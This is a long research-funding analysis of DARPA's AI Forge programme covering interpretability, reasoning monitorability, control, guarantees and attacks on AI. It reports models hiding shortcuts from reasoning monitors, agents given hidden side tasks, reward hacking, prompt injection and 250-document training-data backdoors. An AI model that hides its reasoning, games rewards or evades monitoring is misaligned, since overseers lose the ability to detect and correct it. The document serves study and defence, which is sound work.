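Sparse autoencoders are meant to find features that nobody specified in advance, whereas a probe finds only what its makers chose to look for. A model represents more concepts than it has activations in a layer, so each activation takes part in many concepts and is hard to interpret on its own. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary, perhaps 50 out of 16,000 for a given token. Researchers then read the texts that activate each entry and label it, for example as "legal contracts". They can also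 switch an entry on or off, as in the table above.

Nobody knows which concepts a model really uses, so it is hard to tell whether the dictionary is right. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues therefore tested whether it is useful in practice. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), they compared classifiers built on dictionary entries with ordinary probes on 113 tasks, including cases with little data, wrong labels or a change in the kind of text. The dictionary classifiers sometimes did better on individual tasks, but adding them to the set of available methods did not consistently improve results. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported similarly disappointing results in detecting harmful requests and gave the method lower priority.

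Both results concern detection when someone already knows what to look for. They don't show whether sparse autoencoders help an investigator who doesn't know, which was the better reason for building them. Funders should judge proposals in this area on that use. One possible test is to hide an unusual behaviour in a model and see whether investigators find it sooner with a sparse autoencoder than without one.

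Circuit tracing follows how features influence each other as a model produces an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic replaced parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a more readable substitute made of dictionary-like features, and graphed which features contributed to which. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed features for Texas between the question and the answer, "Austin". The researchers then replaced the Texas features with features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is causal evidence that the model used the intermediate step, because changing it produced the answer they had predicted.

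But the method gave the researchers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The graph also describes the substitute model, which doesn't behave exactly like the original. Anthropic said that understanding the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human effort.

The same study shows that models can explain their own reasoning inaccurately. To add 36 and 59, the model combined one path that estimated the sum with another that worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked how it had done this, it described the method taught in school, carrying the one.

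### Written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Reading this text is the easiest kind of interpretability because it needs no access to activations and no special training. A monitor can search the text for signs that the model is about to cheat. This works only as long as the text reflects what the model is doing, and results from Google show how training can make the two diverge.

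Developers train models by rewarding good solutions, but a model can also learn shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the task, such as code written only to pass the tests. Google analysed a training run that also put pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

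An evaluator who counted the words would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half, although the solutions suggested it had increased. A monitor that relied on the model's own admissions could have caught at most 89% of the shortcuts at the start and 64% at the end.

This was a small run that was not part of any released model, and counts of shortcuts are inexact. But in a similar run after Google had removed the reasoning from view, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the pressure on the reasoning was probably the cause. The same problem would probably arise if a company trained a model against a probe, because the model could learn to avoid setting off the probe instead of avoiding the behaviour.

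Written reasoning may become less useful to monitors even if companies put no such pressure on it. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a December report from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that many of the properties that help monitors catch misbehaviour in new models are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. One test measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing any working for a monitor to read. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the models tested before it solved problems that would take the student about six minutes.

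AISI also explicitly instructed models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

Sometimes nobody knows that a model can control its written reasoning until long after its release. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro does this unusually well, but that the benchmark showing it did not exist when the model came out. An agency can help by funding the same measurements on each new generation of models, which is dull work that a university group might not otherwise keep up. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that the limits of many monitoring techniques are still poorly understood. Putting most of an interpretability budget into methods that need honest written reasoning would be unwise, because models' written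 reasoning may stop being honest before the grants end.

### What AI Forge asks for

The AI Forge guide sets five interpretability problems. It describes the goal of each but gives no numerical targets, so programme managers will have to supply them. The targets must be ones a team can reach quickly, because DARPA's request for information described planned university projects lasting up to a year, with budgets of $750,000 to $3 million or more.

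DARPA observes that many current methods show only that a feature "mattered". It wants causal diagnostics that show which mechanisms inside a model cause a decision and how those mechanisms will behave under stress, so that operators can predict and audit what the model does. Researchers can already do this for short prompts, such as the question about Dallas, but not yet reliably for a model that reads fifty pages of reports.

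To succeed, a team would explain a model's behaviour, write down how the model will act in untested situations, and then test those predictions correctly. The predictions should beat those of a second team that has studied only inputs and outputs, on more than one model. If they don't, studying the internals has added nothing that an operator can use. Universities can study the internals of models whose weights are public, as FAR.AI did, but not those of most leading American models. The guide promises access to frontier-scale models but doesn't specify whether this includes their activations. Applicants should find out before writing a plan that depends on having them.

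An agent may fail at step 400 because of a misleading message it received at step 37. The tracing project in the scoring example addresses this problem. Existing methods mostly study models from outside, by testing short exchanges or by changing one part of a prompt to see whether the answer changes.

The same logic can work on a long record if investigators can replay it. Suppose they restart the agent 20 times from step 37 and it fails 16 times, then correct the message and restart it another 20 times, and it fails twice. That is good evidence that the message was a main cause. A fair test of a method would use recordings in which someone else has planted the cause, and count how often the method finds the right step. It should also include failures with two causes and failures that no single step explains, because a method that always names a single cause will sometimes lead investigators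 to blame the wrong person. Replay is much harder when the agent dealt with live websites or people, because they won't do the same thing twice, so the guide also calls for verifiable records made at the time.

Experts analysing one prompt at a time can't keep up with models that millions of people use. The guide therefore calls for systems that automatically explain a model's behaviour, in text, images, audio and other sensor data, and in terms that suit each user. DARPA's earlier Explainable AI programme similarly aimed to produce explanations that users could act on. Language models can already label features and write fluent accounts of what another model did. DARPA recognises the danger that a fluent explanation can persuade people even when it is false.

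There is some evidence that better tools don't automatically help. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which an AI agent that audits models did no better when it had access to a model's internals. A useful target would be explanations that improve people's decisions. To test this, analysts could predict a model's next errors with and without the explanations, some of which the organisers would have deliberately made wrong. The system would succeed if the analysts predicted better with the true explanations and its built-in checks rejected most of the false ones. Asking analysts whether they found the explanations helpful would be cheaper, but it would reward the fluency that DARPA is worried about.

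**Agents.** An explanation of an AI agent has to cover its goals, plans, tool use and memory. The best current results are again in detection. Hollinsworth and colleagues ran agents in 14 simulated settings and told some of them to pursue a hidden side task alongside their assigned work. After each action, they inserted the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared a probe's scores for the answers "yes" and "no". The probe reached 98.7% on the measure described earlier, against 97.7% for the strongest monitor that read only the agent's actions. This gain is small, so the probe's main advantage is its much lower cost.

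In one run that the researchers show step by step, the probe's score crosses the alarm threshold just as the side task begins. An operator would know when to stop the agent but not where the unwanted goal came from. In these experiments, the researchers had planted the goal themselves. DARPA wants tools that generate testable hypotheses about the origin of a deviation, such as a particular stage of training. A team would succeed if it could identify the origin in agents that other people had altered, and then remove the behaviour by correcting only that stage.

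**AI-made science.** The last problem is how to check the results of AI systems that know more than the experts who review them. Computers can often check formal proofs and code. A new hypothesis in biology is harder to check, since the decisive experiment may take years and the evidence may be disputed. Researchers increasingly use AI to grade AI in such cases, but the grader may itself be unreliable. DARPA wants each result to come with traceable evidence that others can examine.

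Researchers could test such packages by planting errors in AI-written studies and checking whether reviewers find more of them with the package than without it. Laboratories could also repeat a sample of the experiments to see whether the results that the package rated as reliable hold up more often than the others. None of this requires knowing how the AI system works inside, so the research, though worthwhile, would fit better in a programme on evaluation.

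DARPA and its partners seem to have reached the same view. The AI Forge portal hosted by GovSignals now has a second list of problems, which moves the checking of AI-made science to a new heading, AI assurance. The list has only two entries under interpretability, "Predict Emerging Failure" and "Establish Causal Accountability". These match the difference between a detector and an explanation fairly well, since correlation may be enough to predict a failure but not to establish its cause. The shorter list should make proposals easier to compare because applicants now have to choose which kind of evidence they will produce.

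DARPA plans to revise its list of priorities every six months, so a one-year project could end under different priorities from those it started with. Frequent revision suits work on detectors, which can go out of date with each new model, but is less suited to causal research. An agency that wants general knowledge of how models work will probably need to award some longer grants outside AI Forge.

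### How much understanding is enough

Some people doubt that anyone will ever fully understand a large model. It contains hundreds of billions of numbers, and its maker may replace it within months. If each prompt takes four hours to analyse, 1,000 prompts would keep one person busy for about two years. Circuit tracing also explained only a quarter of the prompts that Anthropic tried. Automation may reduce the labour, but a model's answer may depend on thousands of small influences that don't add up to anything a person could follow. Any short explanation would then leave out part of the truth, however good the tools became.

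The usual reply is that audits don't need full understanding. The intelligence office wants to know why its model invents casualty figures and whether a repair works. If switching off one feature removes most of the errors, and the result holds on new reports, the office has what it needs, even if it doesn't understand the rest of the model. An investigator asking why an agent shipped the wrong parts has an equally limited question.

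This reply seems right for problems people have already noticed, but it is much weaker when an auditor has to certify that a model has no dangerous tendencies at all. A search that finds no hidden goal may simply have missed one. The quarter of prompts that researchers could explain are also likely to be among the simpler ones, so good behaviour on them is weak evidence about the rest. A probe trained on known kinds of lying may not detect a new kind.

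Google's probes caught many harmful requests using little compute but did little to stop attackers who adapted. These results support a more modest role for interpretability, for now, than advocates of federal funding sometimes promise. In *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, for example, the Federation of American Scientists argues that interpretability could become a "front‑line defense against vulnerabilities".

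Partial explanations are still worth funding if researchers state in advance what each explanation will allow an auditor to conclude. An agency can check and use a claim such as "This change removes 80% of the invented figures on new reports", but not one such as "We now understand how the model summarises". An agency also needs ways to limit what a system can do, whether or not anyone understands it, to protect against dangers that nobody has thought to look for.

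## Funding research on control and guarantees

The AI Forge guide includes limits on what a system can do as part of AI control, but its main aim for control is to build systems that do what their operators intend. DARPA wants control research to help people specify goals, prevent unintended behaviour, correct a system quickly and keep overseeing it as it becomes more capable.

Many AI safety researchers use the word "control" more narrowly. The control chapter of *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a statement of research priorities, covers monitoring, intervention and the handling of highly capable systems. Some researchers go further and assume that the model may be working against its operator. In one of their methods, a trusted model reviews an untrusted model's code before anyone runs it. These researchers would usually call DARPA's main aim "alignment". Two proposals on "AI control"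 may therefore have little in common, and reviewers should check whether each is meant to give a model the right goal or to prevent harm from a model with the wrong one.

### How a system gets the wrong goal

Goal misspecification occurs when the reward or training objective doesn't capture what people want. In *Incident-Arena* (2026), which tests AI agents on repairing computer systems, some agents deliberately made a temporary recovery instead of a lasting repair because that was enough to pass the checks. An agent that is rewarded when a service responds has no incentive to find out why the service failed. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), designers can also get the reward roughly right but leave a bug or an unstated constraint that the agent exploits. Fixing this usually means changing the training environment, whereas fixing a flawed reward means changing the scoring.

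In goal misgeneralisation, the training objective is correct, but the system learns a different goal that produces the same results during training. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes the standard example, a video game in which the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level during training. When researchers moved the coin, the agents still got past the obstacles skilfully but ignored the coin and headed for the end. Language models can make a similar mistake. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes models trained on questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models learned to prefer that position, and further training on unbiased questions reversed the preference only unevenly.

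DARPA defines misgeneralisation differently, as a learned capability that "fails catastrophically" in a new situation. The agents in the coin game remained capable but pursued the wrong goal. The difference matters to a funder because operators will usually notice a system that breaks down, but may trust one that competently does the wrong thing. A team that shows only that its model stays accurate in new settings has therefore not addressed misgeneralisation.

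Moving the coin during training would probably have helped in the coin game, though a better reward would not have. But designers can only vary what they think of, and even correct training data may not determine what a model learns. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that a model trained on correct labels could learn to give either the correct label or the label a human engineer would give. Nobody can tell which it has learned until it is given a case that would fool the engineer.

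Tests of current models also give limited reassurance. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), models exploited flaws in their tasks at rates ranging from 0% for two Claude models to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. But *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which planted loopholes in 21 text games, found that a model's behaviour in one setting did not predict its behaviour in another. A score of 0% on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave on a new task.

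Research that predicts which goal a system will learn would be more useful to testers than another count of exploits. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is an early attempt. The researchers trained simple agents in more than 100 ways, tested each in over 250 unfamiliar environments, and found a method that predicted the agents' behaviour from their training fairly well. Nobody yet knows whether the method would work for large language models. Another approach is to grade each step of a model's reasoning instead of only the final answer. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the evidence for this comes mainly from mathematics, and doesn't show that graders would notice an agent pursuing the wrong objective through a long task.

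### Knowing when to ask

A system that is uncertain what to do can refer the decision to a person, which researchers call deferral. To do this at the right times, it needs calibrated uncertainty. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 90 of every 100 answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct.

Suppose an error costs 20 and asking a person, who always knows the answer, costs 1. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, acting alone costs 20 × (1 − *p*) on average. That is more than 1 whenever *p* is below 95%, so the model should ask below that level and act above it. Poor calibration leads to the wrong choice in both directions:

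| Reported confidence | True chance of being right | What the model does | Expected cost | Cost of the better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 85% | Acts alone | 3 | 1 |
| 85% | 85% | Asks | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 99% | Asks | 1 | 0.2 |
| 99% | 99% | Acts alone | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The threshold depends on the cost of an error and how often the person is wrong. If an error cost 200, the model should ask below 99.5%. In the original example, if the person were wrong 2% of the time, asking would cost 1.4 and the threshold would fall to 93%.

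A funder should require teams to show that a model's confidence separates its good answers from its bad ones, because calibration alone doesn't show this. A model that reports 85% confidence on every question and is right 85% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but it would ask every time, at an average cost of 1. If it could separate the half of the questions it gets right 99% of the time from the half it gets right 71% of the time, it could act on the easier half and ask about the rest, which would reduce the average cost to 0.6.

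*ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and that newer models were not always better calibrated. Poor calibration may be easy to correct on familiar kinds of question. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the gap between stated confidence and accuracy averaged 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. A simple statistical correction, fitted on questions with known answers, cut the gap to about three points or less.

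Keeping a model calibrated is much harder when conditions change, which is when an operator most needs it to ask for help. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) fitted a correction on one set of questions and applied it to another, but could offer no firm guarantee for the second set. Companies can already correct confidence scores on their own customers' questions, so there is a stronger case for spending public money on research into unfamiliar conditions.

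Doubt about an answer is also different from doubt about the goal. The agents in the coin game could have been perfectly calibrated about their chance of reaching the end of the level and still have had no reason to ask whether that was the intended goal. Most calibration tests use questions with known answers, so they don't measure doubt about the goal. Training a model to ask questions can also teach it to ask when it doesn't need to. *Institutional AI* describes a test in which the language model Gopher had to evaluate expressions and could ask for missing values. It asked questions even when it had every value, apparently because it had learned to ask something before answering.

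### AI Forge's control challenges

DARPA's challenge on steerability combines these problems by calling for models that pursue the intended outcome and ask for help when needed. DARPA considers external filters too brittle for this and wants the model itself to have the ability, perhaps through further training, changes to its internal representations or a built-in estimate of uncertainty. In *Frontier AI for National Security*, the programme's manager, Marge (2026), summarised the aim of the control research as mechanisms that "reliably yield control".

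A programme manager could test this with 200 tasks, changing the operator's orders partway through 100 of them. A model might notice 90 of the changes and ask what to do, but also ask needlessly in five of the other tasks. If each miss is as bad as 20 questions, as assumed above, its ten misses and 95 questions are equivalent to 295 questions. A model that asked every time would ask only 200. With the same five needless questions, the first model would have to miss fewer than five changes to do better than always asking. A target for steerability therefore means little unless it weighs errors against questions.

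AI Forge's revised list, on the GovSignals portal, keeps this challenge under the title "Verify Steerability as Objectives and Conditions Change". The new wording should help applicants avoid duplicating commercial work, because companies already have good reason to make models follow fixed instructions.

The provenance challenge concerns a verifiable record of what a system was built from and how it has changed. AI Forge aims to let operators find out exactly what software is running, which parts an AI wrote, what has changed since the last version and how the risk has changed with it. This is becoming harder as AI agents write code, create training data and adjust other models, because one agent's mistake can pass into everything built on its work. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) covers provenance in another sense, the origin of a text or picture, which can be traced with tools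 such as watermarks in AI-generated content.

DARPA suggests cryptographic signatures, secure stores for components, training runs that others can reproduce, and "diff testing", which compares how two versions behave. A signature can show who issued a file and that nobody has altered it since, but a properly signed model may still behave badly. Checking behaviour requires diff testing, which has to compare individual cases. For instance, the old and new versions of a summarising model might each invent a figure in 20 of the same 2,000 reports. If only five reports are among the 20 for both versions, the update has fixed 15 errors and introduced 15 others, possibly all in one language, but the average error rate is still 1%.

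Other funders have been interested in provenance since at least December 2024, when AISF's *AI Agent Verification and Evaluation* invited proposals for systems to track the provenance of AI agents. AI Forge's revised list no longer has a heading for provenance. Some of the work may fit under the new heading on maintaining assurance over time, but an agency that wants a full programme on provenance will probably have to fund it elsewhere. The components that AI systems make are the best target, since software companies already sign and track ordinary code.

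The containment challenge is to keep an agent's actions, permissions and access to information within verifiable limits even if nobody can trust the agent. The runtime intervention challenge is to correct or pause an agent as soon as it departs from its operator's intent, without disrupting the mission. Another control challenge, predictive evaluation, concerns evidence for deployment decisions.

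### What a guarantee can cover

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a precisely stated requirement for every possible input. For example, if an AI system recommends doses to a hospital pump and a small program limits the pump to 10 milligrams an hour, engineers can prove that the program enforces the limit whatever the AI recommends. Testing could not prove this, because no number of tests could cover every case.

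However, the proof covers only the numbers inside the program, and the hospital cares about the drug in the patient's blood. If a pharmacist loads a bag that is twice as strong as its label, the pump will deliver 20 milligrams an hour while the program records 10. The proof is still correct, but its assumption that the label is accurate is false. The hospital needs some other check on the bags, because a proof about the software can't verify what is in them.

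Useful properties of a large language model itself are far harder to prove. Researchers can prove some narrow properties of neural networks, for example that small changes to an input won't change the output. But a faithful summary has no mathematical definition, so nobody can prove that a model always writes one.

Statistical guarantees don't require such a definition, because people can judge a sample of outputs. These guarantees limit how often errors occur but don't rule out any particular error. By the rule of thumb used in the office's check of 300 drafts, showing that the error rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 summaries without an error. An office that writes 1,000 summaries a month would need two and a half years to collect them, and by then its supplier would probably have replaced the model. The guarantee also lapses if new cases stop resembling the sample.

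*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) applies this method to deferral. A model answers alone when its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise passes the question to a person. The researchers measure coverage, the share of questions the model answers alone, and risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. They then choose a threshold that puts a statistical limit on the risk. A model that answers 600 of 1,000 questions and gets 30 wrong has 60% coverage and 5% risk.

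Officials need to check which error rate a guarantee limits. As *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* explains, some methods limit the chance that a system will release a wrong answer to a question. In the example, that is 30 out of 1,000 questions, or 3%. An office that took 3% as the error rate among the answers it received would underestimate that rate.

### AI Quantified

DARPA's programme AI Quantified tests whether mathematics can make evaluations more predictive. Its call for proposals, *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024), sets out the hypothesis that mathematical methods, with better measurement and modelling, will allow "guaranteed quantification of AI capabilities". The programme's web page, also titled *Artificial Intelligence Quantified*, explains that evaluators currently give AI systems quizzes, but there is no reason to expect the same answers after even a simple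 rewording of the questions.

The programme covers three levels of generality. Researchers try to predict how a model will do on specific problems close to those already tested, then on whole classes of problem such as logical reasoning. At the most general level, they try to work out which model design will suit a class of problems, ideally before anyone trains the model. Mathematicians develop the theory and separate teams test it at scale. DARPA does not let one organisation lead or join teams on both sides, which makes it harder for theorists to choose tests that favour their own work. In *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025), the software company Kitware announced a $3.7 million contract to lead the testing.

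For specific problems, predictions have to come within 5% of the test result. This target is reasonable for average performance but loose for rare failures. If a model is right 99% of the time, a prediction of 95% would meet the target, even though it puts the error rate at 5% instead of 1%. The office with the summarising tool could not base a decision on that prediction. A programme that aims to help with high-stakes uses should set a separate target for predicted error rates.

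The programme has two 18-month phases. DARPA gave January 2025 as the start date for budgeting, which would put the end of the second phase in early 2028. Research partly funded by the programme includes *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025), which presents a theory of how well models learn from examples in a prompt. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) links a model's internal workings to whether it can solve the same arithmetic in another format. Both papers address the right kind of question, but in settings much simpler than those in an intelligence office.

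In the summary of *Combining theory and benchmarks*, a talk on the first year of AI Quantified, DARPA's Patrick Shafto said that evaluators had "essentially no way to guarantee or even predict performance in deployment" at the outset. The programme's web page reports no results against the 5% target. For now, the programme is better described as research on prediction than as a source of guarantees, and reliable predictions would be valuable enough to justify it.

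### The proof that NIST announced

In June 2026 NIST announced a proof by one of its senior scientists, Apostol Vassilev, that no finite set of guardrails can protect an AI system against every adversarial prompt. Guardrails are the rules and filters that block forbidden requests. The proof extends the work of the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true statement.

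*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) argues that a checker that verifies proofs about forbidden prompts can never verify that a particular prompt can be produced only by a program longer than, say, a million bits. This is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts if they can be of any length, because there are only finitely many shorter programs. If the checker could verify a proof of this for one prompt, a short program could search through all possible proofs until it found one, then print the prompt. That program would need about 20 bits to store the number one million, plus perhaps 10,000 bits of fixed instructions. It would therefore be much shorter than a million bits and still print a prompt that only longer programs can produce, which is a contradiction.

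This shows a limit on what a checker can prove about the length of programs. But a filter can block a prompt without knowing the length of the shortest program that prints it, so Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy doesn't follow from the theorem. A filter that rejects every prompt is a finite rule that stops every attack, although it makes the system useless. To rule out a perfect filter, a theorem would also have to cover the requests that the system must accept.

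In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) considers a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI assistant and decides which may run. He proves that no set of rules with checkable evidence can approve all the safe programs and only those. One of his example programs searches for an even number above two that is not the sum of two primes, and does something forbidden only if it finds one. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody had settled when he wrote. Running it for a million steps without incident would not show that the next step is safe.

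Pérez-Acle finds that if the rules cover only a program's first steps, up to a fixed limit, the gatekeeper can always reach an answer, but for some programs this takes about as much work as running them to the limit. If the gatekeeper may turn away some safe programs, it can also work from a checkable list that includes every program it must allow and none that it must refuse. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, the difficulty came from programs built to cause it, not from typical ones. These results count against promising to judge every program correctly, but they leave plenty of room for research on useful classes of programs that people can verify.

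NIST's practical advice is sound even though the theorem doesn't establish it. Vassilev recommends that organisations keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make attacks require more resources than attackers have. Google's experience with attackers who kept adjusting their prompts until one worked supports this advice more directly than Gödel's work does. An agency should not cite the announcement as a reason to stop funding research on guarantees.

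### Requirements that are never complete

A more serious objection is that nobody can fully specify a real task. Suppose the intelligence office requires every number in a summary to appear in the source. A program can check this, and engineers can prove that the program never misses a violation. But if 40 people were rescued according to the source and 40 were killed according to the summary, the summary passes. The office could add a rule to catch this error and later find another that gets through. A certificate might even do harm if officials took "verified" to mean that the summaries were true.

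*The Alignment Trap* (2025) makes an extreme version of this objection. It argues that safety-critical engineering depends on listing the situations a system may face, but people use AI precisely where they can't make such a list, so a "safety-critical AI system" would be a contradiction in terms.

This argument is persuasive when the guarantee is that an AI system will do a whole task well, but engineers can often guarantee something narrower. The limit on the hospital pump doesn't depend on a list of every patient and illness. It won't ensure that the AI recommends the right dose, and a dose that is too low can also kill. But if doses above the limit would cause 30 of 50 expected injuries a year, a working limit could prevent most of those 30. The hospital would still need other methods for the other 20.

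Research on guarantees is most worth funding where people can state a severe harm precisely and prevent it without making the system useless. Applicants should name the property they intend to prove, list the assumptions about the world that the proof depends on, and explain how an operator would notice if one of them failed. A proposal to prove that a model is "aligned" or "safe" in general can't meet these conditions. When the requirements don't cover a case, the system has to recognise this and ask, so research on deferral is also needed.

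## Funding research on attacks and defences

In the hospital pump example, the pharmacist loaded the wrong bag by accident. An attacker would look for the bag that does the most harm, which changes what test results mean. Suppose a summarising model makes a serious error on one report in 10,000. An office that processes 1,000 reports a month would see about one error every ten months. But someone who discovers which wording causes the error can put that wording in every article they publish, so the average error rate is a poor measure of the office's risk from attack.

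### Why AI security needs its own research

AI systems run on ordinary computers and need ordinary security, such as protecting servers from thieves who would copy a model. The attacks that need separate research exploit the way models learn from data. Engineers can usually fix a flaw in a conventional program by finding and correcting the faulty lines. A model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers, so there is seldom a faulty line to find. Developers can train the model to refuse a harmful request, but it may still answer if the request is reworded.

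Cryptographers can prove that a good cipher is secure under stated conditions. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's guide to attacks on AI, points out that widely used machine learning algorithms have no comparable proofs. Developers adopt most defences because they seem to work, and a new kind of attack may defeat them. The problem remains despite more than 11,000 papers on the subject between 2021 and July 2024, by the guide's count.

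Another weakness of language models is that their filters often have to guess what a person means. In his paper on guardrails, Vassilev gives the example of a request to explain how people break the encryption that banks use. A historian, a cryptography student and a thief might all ask this in the same words. A filter that reads only the text can't tell them apart, however well its makers train it.

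### The classes of attack

NIST's guide classifies attacks by what the attacker wants, controls and knows. An attacker may want to make a system unavailable, make it give wrong answers or extract private information. With models that generate text or images, the attacker may also want to get round the developer's limits on use. Five kinds of attack come up most often in research proposals:

| Attack | What the attacker does | Example |
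|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Alters an input so that a trained model misjudges it | Small changes to a photograph hide a vehicle from a classifier |
| Poisoning | Plants or alters training data | Invented articles teach a model a false account of a battle |
| Backdoor | Uses poisoning to plant a hidden response to a trigger | A model leaves out bad news whenever a certain phrase appears |
| Prompt injection | Gives a model instructions that conflict with its intended ones | A news article contains a hidden order to the summarising model |
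| Extraction | Questions a model to recover its training data or copy the model | Repeated questions bring out names from confidential reports |

Prompt injection is direct when the user types the instruction and indirect when the model reads it in a document or on a web page. Indirect injection is the greater risk for the office with the summarising tool, because its analysts are trustworthy but the news sources that the tool reads may not be.

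How to interpret a defence's test results depends on what the attacker knows. In a white-box test, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its defences, while in a black-box test the attacker can only send inputs and look at the outputs. If one team stops 95% of black-box attacks and another stops 60% of white-box attacks, nobody can tell from those figures which defence is better. White-box tests are harsher than most real attacks, but they are realistic for any model whose weights are public. A funder should require every applicant to state what the attacker is assumed to know and control.

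### A few hundred poisoned documents

Developers train large models on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%, to poison a model. A model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) might learn from 260 billion tokens, and 0.1% of those would fill about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. On that assumption, larger models would be harder to poison because they learn from more text.

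Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and several universities and institutes tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data to create a backdoor that made the model write gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. They measured success by comparing how unpredictable the model's text was with and without the trigger.

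The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in two other experiments. They first taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, with poisoned examples making up between 0.1% and 5% of the data. The attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They then further trained finished models on data that included a backdoor for harmful requests. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

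These results don't show that anyone can plant a dangerous backdoor in a frontier model with 250 documents. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and the largest model in the study was much smaller than the leading commercial ones. An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor that switched languages. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

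Evidence is mixed on whether the effects of poisoned data survive later training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that backdoors from the first stage of training survived clean later training and grew stronger with model size, though they varied the share of poisoned text rather than using a fixed number of poisoned documents. A different kind of poisoning seems to fade. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), models learned a preference from planted public discussions. After training as assistants, a 65-million-parameter model kept about 40% of the effect, while models more than ten times larger kept less than 15%. One possible explanation is that a preference shows up in ordinary conversation, where later training can correct it, but a backdoor stays hidden until someone uses the trigger.

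The share of bad data still matters when the aim is to make a model worse overall. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how well models predicted clean text after training on partly corrupted data. The damage grew roughly as a power of the corrupted share, with an exponent that changed with model size and training length. An attacker may therefore need a great deal of text to ruin a model but very little to plant a hidden backdoor.

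### What to ask of a defence against poisoning

A funder who judges defences by the percentage of poisoned data they allow may pay for one that does almost nothing. For example, a team could keep a promise to hold poisoned data below 0.01% of a training set of 260 billion tokens and still let in more than 15,000 poisoned documents.

A filter that removes 90% of poisoned documents is useful even though it doesn't rule out an attack. If an attacker plants 250 documents, only 25 get through, which is probably too few. To get 250 through, the attacker has to plant 2,500, ten times as many as without the filter. Funders can compare defences by this factor, so teams should report how many poisoned documents an attack needs with and without the defence, for models of several sizes, after training is complete.

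DARPA bases the first of AI Forge's five robustness challenges on the same evidence. In the programme's guide, DARPA accepts that probably nobody can guarantee the integrity of data collected from the whole internet, and warns of attacks that use a small, constant number of files. It asks for ways to cope with data that may be compromised. Researchers could limit how much any part of the data can influence the model, find training methods that resist poisoned data, or devise tests that reveal a backdoor even when the documents that caused it can't be found.

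Engineers can prove a limit on how much poisoned documents influence a simple classifier. They divide the training data into 1,001 parts, train a separate model on each and let the models vote. A poisoned document affects only one part, so it can change at most one vote. If 800 models vote for one answer and 201 for another, 299 poisoned documents, more than the 250 used in the experiments, could at worst make the result 501 to 500, and the answer would stand. But each model would learn from about a thousandth of the data, which is far too little for a good language model. The research problem is to get a similar guarantee without weakening the language model too much.

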